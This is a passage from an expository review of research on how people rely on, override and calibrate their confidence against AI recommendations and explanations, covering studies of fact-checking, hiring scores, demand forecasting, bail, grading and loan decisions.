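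An explanation can also contain a clue to its own error. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it did not, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A contradiction thus seems to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect, but participants still accepted most of these answers. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the effect.

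Readers may use evidence more if they can see it without leaving the page. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people assessed eight claims with an AI fact-checker and could open two evidence documents in the same window. For each claim, they had five minutes to choose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened a link in at most 28% of the cases where they could.

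Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. The kind of written explanation made no significant difference. Participants used wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time with no explanation, 39.5% with reasons for the verdict, and 32.1% with reasons for the AI's uncertainty. They reported basing their decisions on the evidence 67.8% of the time, more often than on anything else.

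All three groups had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence reduced over-reliance. People seem to have partly replaced the evidence with the explanations. In the group without a written explanation, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with one. An explanation that summarised the evidence selectively could mislead people who read nothing else. The researchers also withheld the documents' sources and described the evidence as reasonably reliable, and some participants took statistics as a sign of credibility.

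### Noticing that a recommendation looks wrong

People who suspect a mistake have more reason to check. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, studied this suspicion as "expectation violation", people's sense that a system's output differs from what they expected. Their 218 participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. An algorithm scored each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100%, and participants then gave their own rating. Three scores were accurate, and the other three were 40% too low.

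Participants found the inaccurate scores more surprising than the accurate ones (3.36 compared with 2.74 on a five-point scale). Their own ratings also differed more from the inaccurate scores, by an average of 26.9 points compared with 14.7. In the researchers' statistical model, surprise accounted for 5.3 points of this 12.3-point difference and for all of the difference in trust.

People can therefore detect some large errors by comparing a score with their own reading of a CV. But the link between surprise and deviation is less certain than it appears in the model, because the researchers measured surprise and did not manipulate it. Participants also reported their surprise after giving their own rating, so some may have called a score unexpected because they had just disagreed with it. And someone who ignored the algorithm and judged every applicant accurately would still deviate more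 from a score that was too low than from an accurate one.

Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and final grade, had affected the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One chart showed that an applicant's final grade had strongly lowered the score, although the grade on the CV was above average. The researchers expected such mismatches to alert people to the error. The charts made people feel they understood the algorithm better (3.04 compared with 2.58 on a five-point scale), but did not make them more surprised by inaccurate scores. People who saw the charts also kept their ratings closer to the inaccurate scores than people who did not. The charts had little effect when the scores were accurate.

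The cost-benefit account may explain this. To find the error, a participant had to look up each feature in the CV and decide whether its bar made sense, which is close to the work of assessing the applicant without help. The blue path in the maze, by contrast, marked the error itself. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest instead that having an explanation may have convinced people, whatever it contained. Their experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

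### How much an explanation could help

An explanation may fail to improve decisions because little improvement was possible. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to the model's computation, its plausibility to readers, and its utility in helping them reach a goal. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to measure utility using decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty.

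They start with an ideal user, who knows exactly how the information about a case relates to the outcome and always chooses the action with the best expected result. They compare this user's average score, for example the share of right decisions, with and without the information about each case:

theoretic value = ideal user's score with the information about each case - ideal user's score with only the overall odds

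The second measure concerns real people, whom an experimenter assigns at random to see explanations or not:

behavioural value = people's score with the explanation - people's score without it

The first formula does not include the explanation. A system computes its explanation from the case information and its own prediction, so an ideal user who already has the case information learns nothing new from it. Explanations can help only people who do not fully use the case information. The theoretic value therefore depends on the task and is the same for every explanation. It is the most anyone could gain by using the case information well instead of relying on the overall odds.

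For example, if 70% of a lender's applicants would repay, an officer who approves everyone is right 70% of the time. If an ideal user with the full file would be right 85% of the time, the theoretic value is 15 percentage points. If real officers are right 72% of the time without explanations and 76% with them, the behavioural value is 4 points. If even the ideal user could gain only one point on a task, a disappointing result would be weak evidence about the explanation.

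Guo and colleagues also measure how much useful information people's unaided decisions leave unused. They take the score an ideal user could reach with the full case information and subtract the score that user could reach knowing only those decisions. If people already use nearly all the useful information in a case, an explanation can add little. The full case information must include what only the person knows. If an analyst leaves out what the shop owner said in her interview, the ideal score will be too low.

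The researchers applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their unaided judgements captured at most about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left plenty of room for improvement. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points when the words that had influenced the model were highlighted, and by 8 points when people saw similar reviews. In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Most of the explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own decisions already reflected, and the changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

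Vasconcelos and colleagues had similarly suggested that judging the tone of a review, the task in the second experiment, was too easy for explanations to save much effort. Guo and colleagues argue that their measures would have predicted the poor result, so researchers could first test people without explanations and then choose explanations that supply what those people miss.

However, highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points. The 95% confidence interval of 3 to 10 points overlaps with the interval of 7 to 13 for the real highlighting, so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words the model used. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. The result therefore does not show that people checked the model's reasons.

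Guo and colleagues also dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations must let people verify a recommendation to improve decisions. An explanation could help without revealing the right answer, for instance by showing people that the model is unreliable, which prompts them to use their private information. A loan officer who learns that the model often misjudges shops after a temporary closure still doesn't know whether a particular owner will repay, but knows to ask her about any closure.

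### Training explanations on people's decisions

Developers can also train a model to produce explanations that lead people to better decisions. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, where readers had to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. They took Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-5.4 write a counterpart to each from a summary. The explanations listed cues, such as "Look for em dashes", and left the verdict to the reader.

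The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who saw explanations from leading language models. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time. From these decisions the researchers trained a simulator to predict how likely people were to answer "human" or "AI" for a given text and explanation. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and adjusts towards those that earn higher rewards, to train the open-weight model Qwen 3.6. For each text it wrote eight explanations, and the reward for each was

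reward = log(predicted probability that a person decides correctly)

with small penalties for length and for drifting too far from the original model. The logarithm makes very misleading explanations especially costly. A fall in the predicted probability from 20% to 10% lowers the reward as much as a fall from 80% to 40%.

A new experiment randomly assigned 1,277 people to one of seven conditions. One group saw only the texts, and another saw explanations from the trained model. The other five groups saw explanations from the same base model prepared in different ways:

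- with an ordinary prompt
- with a prompt containing examples of explanations that had helped or misled people
- after training to classify the texts correctly itself
- after training on which explanations people preferred
- after training on decisions by a language model playing the part of a person

| Condition | All texts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
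| Five comparison methods | 51.2% to 55.2% | 59.9% to 63.3% | all below 50% |
| Training on human decisions | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

The comparison methods helped people recognise human writing but left them worse than chance on AI-written texts, partly because the methods' explanations tended to point out signs of human authorship regardless of who wrote the text. For AI-written texts, GPT-5.4 classified 81.4% of the explanations from the model trained on human decisions as pointing towards AI authorship, compared with less than 40% for each comparison method.

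Simulated users were a poor substitute for people. The language model simulating a person was right 76.4% of the time with the original explanations, while real people were close to chance. Shu and colleagues suspect that the model could already recognise AI writing, so its decisions did little to show which explanations a person would need. Training on those decisions was the best of the comparison methods, but people who saw the resulting explanations were still right only 55.2% of the time.

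The researchers repeated the procedure with speeches from the US Congress, asking people whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. Accuracy was 50.7% with the speech alone, 51.2% with explanations from a model prompted with examples, and 61.7% with explanations from a model trained on human decisions.

These gains are large, but they do not show that people became better at catching a model's mistakes. A list of cues that all suggest AI authorship works much like a recommendation, even without a stated verdict, so readers who follow the cues will do well only when the model has picked the right ones. The designers also choose which outcome the training rewards. Shu and colleagues rewarded correct decisions, but they cite earlier work in which Li and Yin used models of human behaviour to alter explanations and steer people towards particular decisions.

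## When people should override, and when they do

A person should override a recommendation when the facts of the case make their own answer better, even if the AI is more accurate on average. Normally, this means they have information the AI lacks or can see a mistake in its recommendation. In studies of decisions about shop stock, prices, bail and school marks, people often overrode a system without either reason, or failed to correct a mistake they could have seen.

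### When an override improves a decision

An AI's average accuracy can hide large differences between types of cases. Suppose a lender's model misjudges 10% of ordinary shops but 40% of shops that recently closed for repairs, while loan officers misjudge 20% of both. If one shop in ten had such a closure, the model would misjudge 13% of all shops, compared with 20% for the officers. Officers who followed the model on ordinary shops and used their own judgement on the rest would misjudge only 11%.

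*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022), a mathematical treatment of combining human and algorithmic judgement, says that people should ideally follow whichever has the lower error in each kind of case. It also says that people are unlikely to use advice this way in practice. People rarely know both error rates for the case in front of them.

Within a single case, private information has to be strong enough to outweigh what the model knows. Say the model puts the shop owner's chance of repaying at 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A repaid loan earns the lender 20 and a default costs it 80, so approving the loan pays only if the odds of repayment are better than 4 to 1. The model recommends refusal. Then the officer hears about the burst pipe and the brother's offer of help, and should revise the odds:

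new odds = model's odds × (how common such information is among borrowers who repay ÷ how common it is among borrowers who default)

If such information is twice as common among borrowers who repay as among those who default, it raises the odds of repayment to 3 to 1. Even when true and relevant, information this weak does not justify an override, so the officer should still refuse. If it is four times as common, the odds rise to 6 to 1 and the officer should approve.

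The multiplication is valid only if the model has not already used the information. One of the Chinese lender's 20,000 variables might record an insurance claim for water damage. Then the 60% would already reflect the burst pipe, and the officer would count it twice. Radiologists seem to make this mistake. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, who found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not allow for the overlap between the two. A radiologist who sees a shadow on a scan and then reads that the AI rates disease as likely may treat these as two separate pieces of evidence, although the AI's assessment was based on the same shadow.

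People can also overrate evidence that only they have. In a later study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to confident AI predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in the precision of their own information and less because they doubted the AI.

### Giving one's own estimate the same weight every time

Many recommendations are numbers, and a person can deviate from a number by a little or a lot. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people tend to settle on a compromise between their own estimate and the algorithm's, and that they use much the same compromise in every case. They call this naive advice weighting:

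final estimate = w × own estimate + (1 - w) × algorithm's estimate

Here w is the weight, between 0 and 1, on the person's own estimate. It stays the same whether or not the person knows something the algorithm doesn't.

Suppose a shop manager is forecasting demand for a product. The algorithm forecasts 100 units, the manager thinks 140, and the weight on the manager's forecast, w, is 0.3, so the final forecast is 0.3 × 140 + 0.7 × 100 = 112. If the manager knows that a street festival will bring demand to 140, the manager has deviated too little from the algorithm's forecast, and 112 is 28 units too low. If the manager knows nothing extra and has read the past sales data less well than the algorithm, the best forecast is 100, so the manager has deviated too much and 112 is 12 units too high.

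Now take ten such products, with a festival affecting three of them. The manager's forecasts miss by 28 units three times and by 12 units seven times, a total of 168 units. The algorithm's forecasts miss by 40 units three times, a total of 120. The manager's compromise looks better if large misses do disproportionate harm. The total squared error is 3,360 for the manager and 4,800 for the algorithm. But a manager who used 140 for the three festival products and 100 for the others would make no error.

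In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues had participants predict demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. Participants did lean towards a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. The weight of 0.3 in the example is also realistic. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants who saw recommendations from two AI systems gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast. But that figure comes from fitting one set of weights to many people's forecasts together, so we can't tell from it whether each person used the same weight in every round.

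Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two remedies. One was feature transparency, telling people what information the algorithm uses, even if its workings stay hidden. This reduced prediction error by 25%. A manager who learns that the algorithm uses past sales and the season can infer that it doesn't account for the festival, and that their own impression of last month's sales adds nothing new. Such a list is a very modest global explanation. It doesn't justify any particular forecast, so it can't make a wrong one sound more plausible.

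The other remedy steered people away from weighting and towards using only their private information to decide how far to deviate from the algorithm. It reduced error by 34%. The manager's 140 might consist of 120 based on past sales plus 20 for the festival. If the algorithm predicts better from past sales, the manager should discard the 120 and add the 20 to the algorithm's 100. Without a festival, the manager would add nothing.

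The gains from feature transparency are consistent with Lu's field experiment, in which loan evaluators' overrides corrected mistakes more often when the evaluators could see an algorithm's main factors. In an ordinary workplace, though, adjusting a recommendation is harder than doing the arithmetic, because nobody tells a shop manager how many extra sales a festival will bring, and a loan officer can't read through 20,000 variables to find what is missing.

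### Overruling a rule that people can read

Seeing more of an algorithm's logic had a less welcome effect at Tapestry, a New York fashion company whose brands included Coach and Kate Spade. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with Tapestry's allocators, the employees who decide how many of each product each store gets. Stores lose sales when they receive too few handbags and are left with unsold stock when they receive too many.

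Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, describes the two models. For half of the decisions, allocators received recommendations from a weighted moving average of the previous three weeks' sales, which anyone can check by hand. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, a store that sold 10 bags last week, 6 the week before and 5 the week before that would get a forecast of 7.8. For the other half, recommendations came from a machine-learning model that looked for patterns in 16 weeks of sales and accounted for promotions and holidays. Allocators could not easily follow how it reached a number. Both models made recommendations that conflicted with allocators' initial judgements.

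The allocators accepted more of the recommendations from the model they could not interpret, and they performed better with it. Where the two models themselves performed similarly, overruling the simple one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision makers, two managers and two developers of the algorithms. When the simple model produced a surprising number, allocators tried to work out what had gone wrong. They made up stories linking the inputs to the output, then overruled the recommendation because of those stories. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, because the allocators believed they understood the process better than they did. For example, an allocator might decide that last week's high sales came from one busload of tourists and would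 not recur. If the allocator had heard about the bus from the store, that would be private information and a good reason to deviate, but a mere guess would not be.

The complex model gave allocators little material for such stories. They also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it, and the interviews suggest that this reassured them when they were unsure what demand would be. DeStefano and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to both factors.

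The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of visible logic, because the models also differed in their data, their complexity and the colleagues' involvement. Some distrust of the simple model was sensible, since an allocator who knew that a holiday was coming had information that a three-week average did not include. The losses in sales and revenue are the best evidence that the allocators overruled the model too often or in the wrong places.

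*Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) offers a theory of why hidden reasoning can persuade people even when they aren't overconfident. Someone who disagrees with an AI can attribute this to attention (the AI noticed something they overlooked) or to comprehension (both looked at the same facts but interpreted them differently). They have more reason to defer when the cause is attention, but unless the AI shows which facts it used, they can't tell which explanation applies and have to allow for both.

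For example, suppose an allocator changes her mind whenever she thinks the model is more than 50% likely to be right. She puts that chance at 80% in a disagreement about attention, where the model used something she missed, and at 40% in one about comprehension. If she can see the model's inputs, she follows it only in disagreements about attention. If she can't, and thinks the two kinds are equally likely, she puts the chance at 60% and follows it every time. If she sees that the model used a three-week average of sales that she has already looked at, she has no reason to think she missed something. The theory also predicts that hiding the reasoning works best on people who often overlook things, because they have more reason to suspect that they have done so again.

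Persuading people more often does not always improve their decisions. When the reasoning is hidden, the allocator in this example also follows the model's recommendation in the comprehension cases, where she thinks the model is more likely wrong than right. In the theory, hiding the reasoning can improve accuracy when decision makers also worry about their careers, which makes them too reluctant to change their minds.

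Other firms' experience suggests that the content of the information matters as much as how readable it is. At the fashion retailer Zara, managers could override a tool that recommended sale prices, and most were more likely to do so when they had too many recommendations to check, according to IESE Business School, though being overloaded gave them no new knowledge about prices. Zara then gave managers easier-to-interpret feedback on the revenue they had achieved, and those who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more. This feedback showed managers how their own decisions had turned out, whereas Tapestry's allocators saw how a recommendation came about, which invited them to argue with it.

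### Judges who override well and badly

Some people override well, so an average over all overrides can mislead. In two field experiments on pricing, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that managers' interventions could reduce a firm's profits, but that their quality varied widely. Interventions that the researchers had predicted were likely to perform poorly were especially damaging.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured the same variation among judges who see an algorithm's recommendation when they set bail. Bail decisions are hard to score because the court finds out whether a defendant commits an offence or misses a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. When a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out what that person would have done. Angelova and colleagues developed quasi-experimental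 methods, which use differences that arise without researchers assigning them, to estimate accuracy despite the missing outcomes.

They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Random overrides make decisions worse when the algorithm is usually right. If it is right in 80% of cases with two options, ten random overrides will on average spoil eight right decisions and correct two wrong ones. The other 10% of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overrode it.

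The judges in the better group were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. For example, a released defendant's arrest for a violent crime might make a judge stricter for weeks, although it is almost no evidence about the next defendant. Angelova and colleagues describe these findings as suggestive because they observed differences between judges and did not give some of them better information. The findings fit well with the experiment on naive advice weighting, where people also did better when they deviated from the algorithm only because of information it lacked.

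A rule against overrides would therefore prevent many bad decisions but also some very good ones. To allow only the good overrides, a court would have to know which judges make them, and a judge's confidence may be a poor guide. Even a judge with good information may hesitate to override if, as McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) propose, the recommendation acts as a default and departing from it has a downside for the judge.

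### Leaving a visible mistake in place

People can also fail to override when the mistake is in front of them and no private information is needed. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise to which someone had supposedly already given 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out. For some teachers the list showed four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. For others it showed one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also varied at random whether the 5 came from a human colleague or an AI grader. Each teacher then gave a grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

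grading fairness gap = |teacher's grade - fair grade|

| The score of 5 was | Average gap, "human" score | Average gap, "AI" score | Estimated effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.386 | 1.586 | +0.302 |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.942 | 1.818 | -0.120, not significant |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3, so on average teachers removed about half of the harsh error regardless of who they believed had made it, though they removed less when they believed it was an AI. The paper's headline figure, a 22% larger gap, comes from dividing the estimated effect, 0.302, by 1.386. This estimate adjusts for the teachers' subjects and counties. The raw averages differ by 0.2, or about 14%.

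The estimate for lenient scores is much less precise. After further adjustments, its 95% confidence interval runs from -0.627 to 0.412, so from this estimate alone, the effect could be as large as the one for harsh scores. A combined analysis of both groups found a significant difference between them, which is better evidence that the direction of the error matters.

It is less clear why a harsh AI score should carry more authority. Goulas and colleagues asked teachers to rate the grader's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and whether they understood its rationale. In their statistical model, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh scores and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The researchers estimated each share separately, so the shares add up to more than 100%. They interpret the result as teachers deferring to an AI that seemed competent.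 But teachers rated human graders as more able than AI graders even in the harsh condition, though by a smaller margin than in the lenient one. This is hard to reconcile with the AI label working by raising perceived ability. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit the grade they chose.

The AI label had a clear effect on harsh scores among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, humanities teachers and those who described themselves as good with technology. The effect was close to zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers and those less at ease with technology. The confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the differences are tentative. Still, schools have reason to doubt that their most technically confident teachers will be the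 best at catching an AI's mistakes.

In their comments, teachers described the kind of private information that can justify an override. One asked whether an AI could take account of a student's illness, or of lessons missed because a teacher was away. Of the comments that expressed reservations about AI grading, about three in four concerned such moral or personal circumstances. In the experiment, however, teachers had a simpler task: counting the correct answers on a list. Real marking rarely comes with such a list, and real AI graders may offer reasons and a record of past accuracy. Goulas and colleagues did not test whether explaining the 5 would have prompted more teachers to count.

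### Asking why a recommendation looks odd

A person who finds a recommendation strange could ask for its reasons before deciding. In *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence*, Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues studied this in an experiment set in the online rental market, using anomalous recommendations, which depart from what a person expects. They compared recommendations that looked like a loss with ones that looked like a gain. For someone who lets a flat at 100 a night, advice to charge 80 would look like a loss and advice to charge 120 like a gain.

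People were significantly less likely to follow a recommendation that looked like a loss. An apparent loss is a poor reason to reject a recommendation, since a flat that stands empty at 100 may earn more at 80. People were less reluctant when the adviser was an AI than when it was a person. Greek teachers similarly let a harsh score stand more often when it came from an AI. Resisting the AI less would help the flat's owner if the price cut was sound, but it harmed the student whose work deserved an 8.

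Seeking an explanation had only a limited effect on whether people followed advice from either a person or an AI. The explanations may still have been useful, because good ones would make people more likely to follow sound advice and less likely to follow unsound advice, and these effects could offset each other. An owner who asks why the price should fall should accept the cut if a large conference in the city has been cancelled, but reject it if the system has recorded a two-bedroom flat as having one bedroom.

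## Seeing how the AI's reasoning differs from one's own

A person who asks for an AI's reasons may discover a mistake in the recommendation or a weakness in their own thinking. In two experiments, people who saw an AI's general logic became less overconfident and got better at choosing which cases to leave to the AI. They did not become measurably better at the task itself, and they lost some confidence about cases that people usually get right.

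### Confidence, calibration and resolution

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, as when a loan officer keeps track of how well she is doing while she works on an application. As von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) describe in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, the officer can't see whether her answer is right, so she relies on cues such as how easily it came to mind, how familiar the case seems and whether anything surprised her. From these she forms a confidence judgement, an estimate of how likely she is to be right. She uses it to decide whether to settle on her answer, look again or hand the case to another person or an AI. On this theory, people hand over a case mainly because they doubt themselves, not because they have compared their ability with the AI's.

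Researchers judge the accuracy of confidence in two ways. Metacognitive calibration compares a person's overall confidence with their overall performance:

calibration = expected share of right answers - actual share of right answers

An estate agent who expects to get 75% of her estimates right but gets 50% right has a score of 25 percentage points, which means she is overconfident. A negative score means underconfidence, and a score of 0 means that expected and actual accuracy match. Resolution is how well a person's confidence separates the cases they get right from those they get wrong.

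Suppose two loan officers each judge ten applications and get seven right. The first is 70% confident about every application. The second is 85% confident about the seven she gets right and 35% confident about the three she gets wrong, which also averages 70%. Both are perfectly calibrated in the sense that their average confidence matches their accuracy, but only the second has any resolution, because she is more confident when she is right. Now suppose each officer hands an AI every case in which she is less than 75% confident. The AI is right 75% of the time, whatever the kind of case. The first officer hands over all ten cases, and an average of 7.5 decisions are right. The second keeps the seven she got right and hands over the other three, for an average of 9.25 right decisions.

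Seeing an AI's logic could affect either measure. In an example from von Zahn and colleagues, a loan officer learns that the AI gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new client, which she had thought unimportant. She wonders whether she has been misjudging new clients, and starts leaving more of those decisions to the AI. This helps if new clients are harder for her to judge, but if the AI has only picked up an accidental pattern in its data, she has lost confidence for no reason.

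### Estate agents and apartment prices

In their first experiment, von Zahn and colleagues had 149 German estate agents estimate the listing prices of four apartments from eight features, such as living space and year of construction. For each apartment, the agent either kept their own estimate or delegated the estimate to an AI. The agents chose before seeing the AI's estimate and could not change their minds, so delegating differs slightly from following a recommendation. They received no feedback until the end. They had to estimate the price even of apartments they delegated, so delegating saved no time.

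All the agents saw the AI's estimates for three example apartments. The researchers randomly assigned some agents to also see a global explanation, which graphed how each feature affected the AI's estimates. The graph for year of construction was U-shaped, because very old and very new buildings raised the estimate while buildings from the 1960s lowered it. An agent who had assumed that newer buildings always cost more could see from this graph that the AI did not. The system had no record of how any agent reasoned, so the agents had to compare their reasoning with the AI's themselves.

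| Measure | No explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates agents expected to get within 10% of the listing price | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Estimates they did get within 10% | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Overconfidence | 43.3 points | 29.3 points |
| Apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Mean error, apartments kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
| Mean error, apartments delegated | €130,366 | €91,992 |
| Mean error, all apartments | €335,426 | €183,929 |

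About three quarters of the fall in overconfidence came from lower confidence, and the rest came from a rise in accuracy that was not statistically significant. The agents' beliefs about the AI's accuracy did not change significantly either, which suggests that they had revised their opinion of themselves. Their trust in the AI rose, however, by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. In the researchers' statistical model, trust accounted for about 31% of the increase in delegation but did not explain why the agents got better at choosing which apartments to delegate.

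The agents would still have done better to delegate every apartment to the AI, because its mean error across all of them was €113,524. If each apartment had been assigned to the agent or the AI, whichever was more accurate, the mean error would have been €92,450.

More delegation explains only part of the improvement. If the agents without explanations had delegated 54% of apartments, and their average errors on kept and delegated apartments had each stayed the same, their overall mean error would have fallen only to about €290,000. The rest of the improvement must come from better choices about which apartments to keep, better pricing, or chance.

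To separate better choices from better pricing, the researchers made agents decide about one of the four apartments before seeing its features. If the graphs had taught agents to price better, their errors on apartments kept blind should also have been smaller. The explanation made almost no difference to those errors, an estimated €718.

The same analysis suggests that agents without explanations chose badly. Their errors were about €139,000 larger on apartments they kept after seeing the features than on those they kept without seeing them, as if the details had led them to choose apartments they would misprice. Agents who had seen the explanation made errors about €35,000 smaller on the apartments they kept after seeing the features. But both the €139,000 difference and the difference between the explanation's effects on the two kinds of apartment are significant only at the 10% level.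 Agents may therefore have learned something about pricing that the experiment was too small to detect.

Von Zahn and colleagues also estimate that better calibration accounts for 23% of the increase in delegation and 38% of the fall in errors on apartments the agents kept. The second figure is hard to interpret because a calibration score already includes the agent's own accuracy, so an agent who prices well will tend to have both a better score and smaller errors.

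### Confidence in individual loans

The second experiment measured resolution, which was not possible in the first because agents had reported only their overall confidence. Von Zahn and colleagues recruited 200 people who worked in finance and insurance and kept 152 after excluding those who had not paid attention. Participants predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 real loans, using six facts such as the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan. They knew half the borrowers had defaulted. For each loan, they stated their confidence in their own prediction and chose whether to delegate it.

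The main effects were similar to those of the first experiment but smaller. Overconfidence fell from 11.8 points to 4.2, delegation rose from 53.5% to 59.1%, and the share of correct predictions rose from 63.2% to 66.0%. Participants again did not change their beliefs about the AI's overall accuracy.

To measure resolution, the researchers divided the loans by how well a separate group of people had predicted them without help. On "easy" loans, at least 70% of that group had been right.

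| Loans | Accuracy without help | Confidence, no explanation | Confidence, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Hard | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |

Without an explanation, participants were only 2.3 points more confident about easy loans than about hard ones, although accuracy differed by 34.3 points between the two. The explanation widened the confidence gap to 5.2 points. This improved resolution, but confidence was still a poor guide to which loans participants were likely to get wrong.

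In the working-paper version, von Zahn and colleagues warn that explanations may lower people's confidence even when they perform well. The table shows that the explanation increased participants' underconfidence about easy loans from 10.7 points to 14.3 and reduced their overconfidence about hard loans from 21.3 points to 14.8. The loss of confidence on easy loans did no clear harm in this experiment, since participants did not delegate significantly more of them or do significantly worse on them. On hard loans, they delegated more and made more accurate predictions.

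The published results do not show separately what happened to the best predictors, and the results for easy loans cannot stand in for theirs. An experienced officer whose logic is better than the AI's would also notice a difference, and might wrongly conclude that she was at fault. The researchers warn that some experts may come to undervalue their abilities, hand over work they do well, and become slower and more cautious.

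### Whether the difference in logic is what matters

People can lose confidence without gaining self-knowledge. If a discouraging message lowered everyone's confidence by ten points, a group that was overconfident by 20 points would become better calibrated without anyone learning which cases they found hard. The same message would make a perfectly calibrated group underconfident by ten points. Both groups in von Zahn and colleagues' study started out overconfident, so their better calibration alone can't rule out general discouragement.

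The loan experiment gives better evidence, because confidence fell more on hard loans (6.5 points) than on easy ones (3.6). When participants rated loans without seeing any details, their confidence fell by about the same amount for both kinds. The explanation therefore seems to have caused some general loss of confidence, plus a smaller loss specific to the cases people tend to get wrong.

Von Zahn and colleagues argue that explanations lower people's confidence when people notice that the AI reasons differently from them. After seeing the explanation, participants rated how similar the AI's approach was to their own on a seven-point scale. Among those who rated it above 5, confidence hardly changed, apart from a marginally significant rise on easy loans. Among those who rated it 5 or less, confidence fell substantially, and more on hard loans than on easy ones.

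This fits the theory, but the evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison because the researchers did not vary how similar the AI's logic was to each person's. They compared each of the two explanation subgroups with everyone who had seen no explanation. Confident people may be more inclined to say that a capable AI thinks as they do, in which case the first subgroup would have looked more confident even if the explanation had affected everyone equally. The label "low alignment" is also too strong for a rating of 5, which is above the middle of the scale and means that the person saw some similarity. A stronger test would randomly assign people to an AI whose logic matched or contradicted the logic they had described beforehand. It could also include an AI whose unusual logic was wrong, to see whether people lost confidence then too.

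### People who overrate themselves

An earlier experiment looked at the same link between self-confidence and reliance, with a different kind of explanation. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered multiple-choice logical reasoning questions, each before and after seeing an AI's advice. The AI was right on four of every six questions. After the first six, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

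| First six questions | Underestimated their score | Estimated it accurately | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| RAIR | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| RSR | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's right answers less than half as often as those who judged themselves accurately. He and colleagues conclude that inflated self-assessment leads to under-reliance. But the overestimators also gave up more of their own right answers when the AI was wrong (though not significantly more), so they did not simply stick to their own answers.

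The causation may also run the other way, because rejecting good advice lowers a person's score and can put them in the overestimating group, whatever they thought of their ability beforehand. For example, a person who expects four right answers and gets three has overestimated their score. If they had accepted one more right recommendation, they would have scored four and counted as accurate.

Some participants saw explanations that highlighted the five passages of text that most influenced the AI's recommendation. The highlights had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy, including among people who overestimated themselves, and did not help people correct their self-assessments. He and colleagues suggest that the highlights were hard to use because people had to work out for themselves how the passages fitted together.

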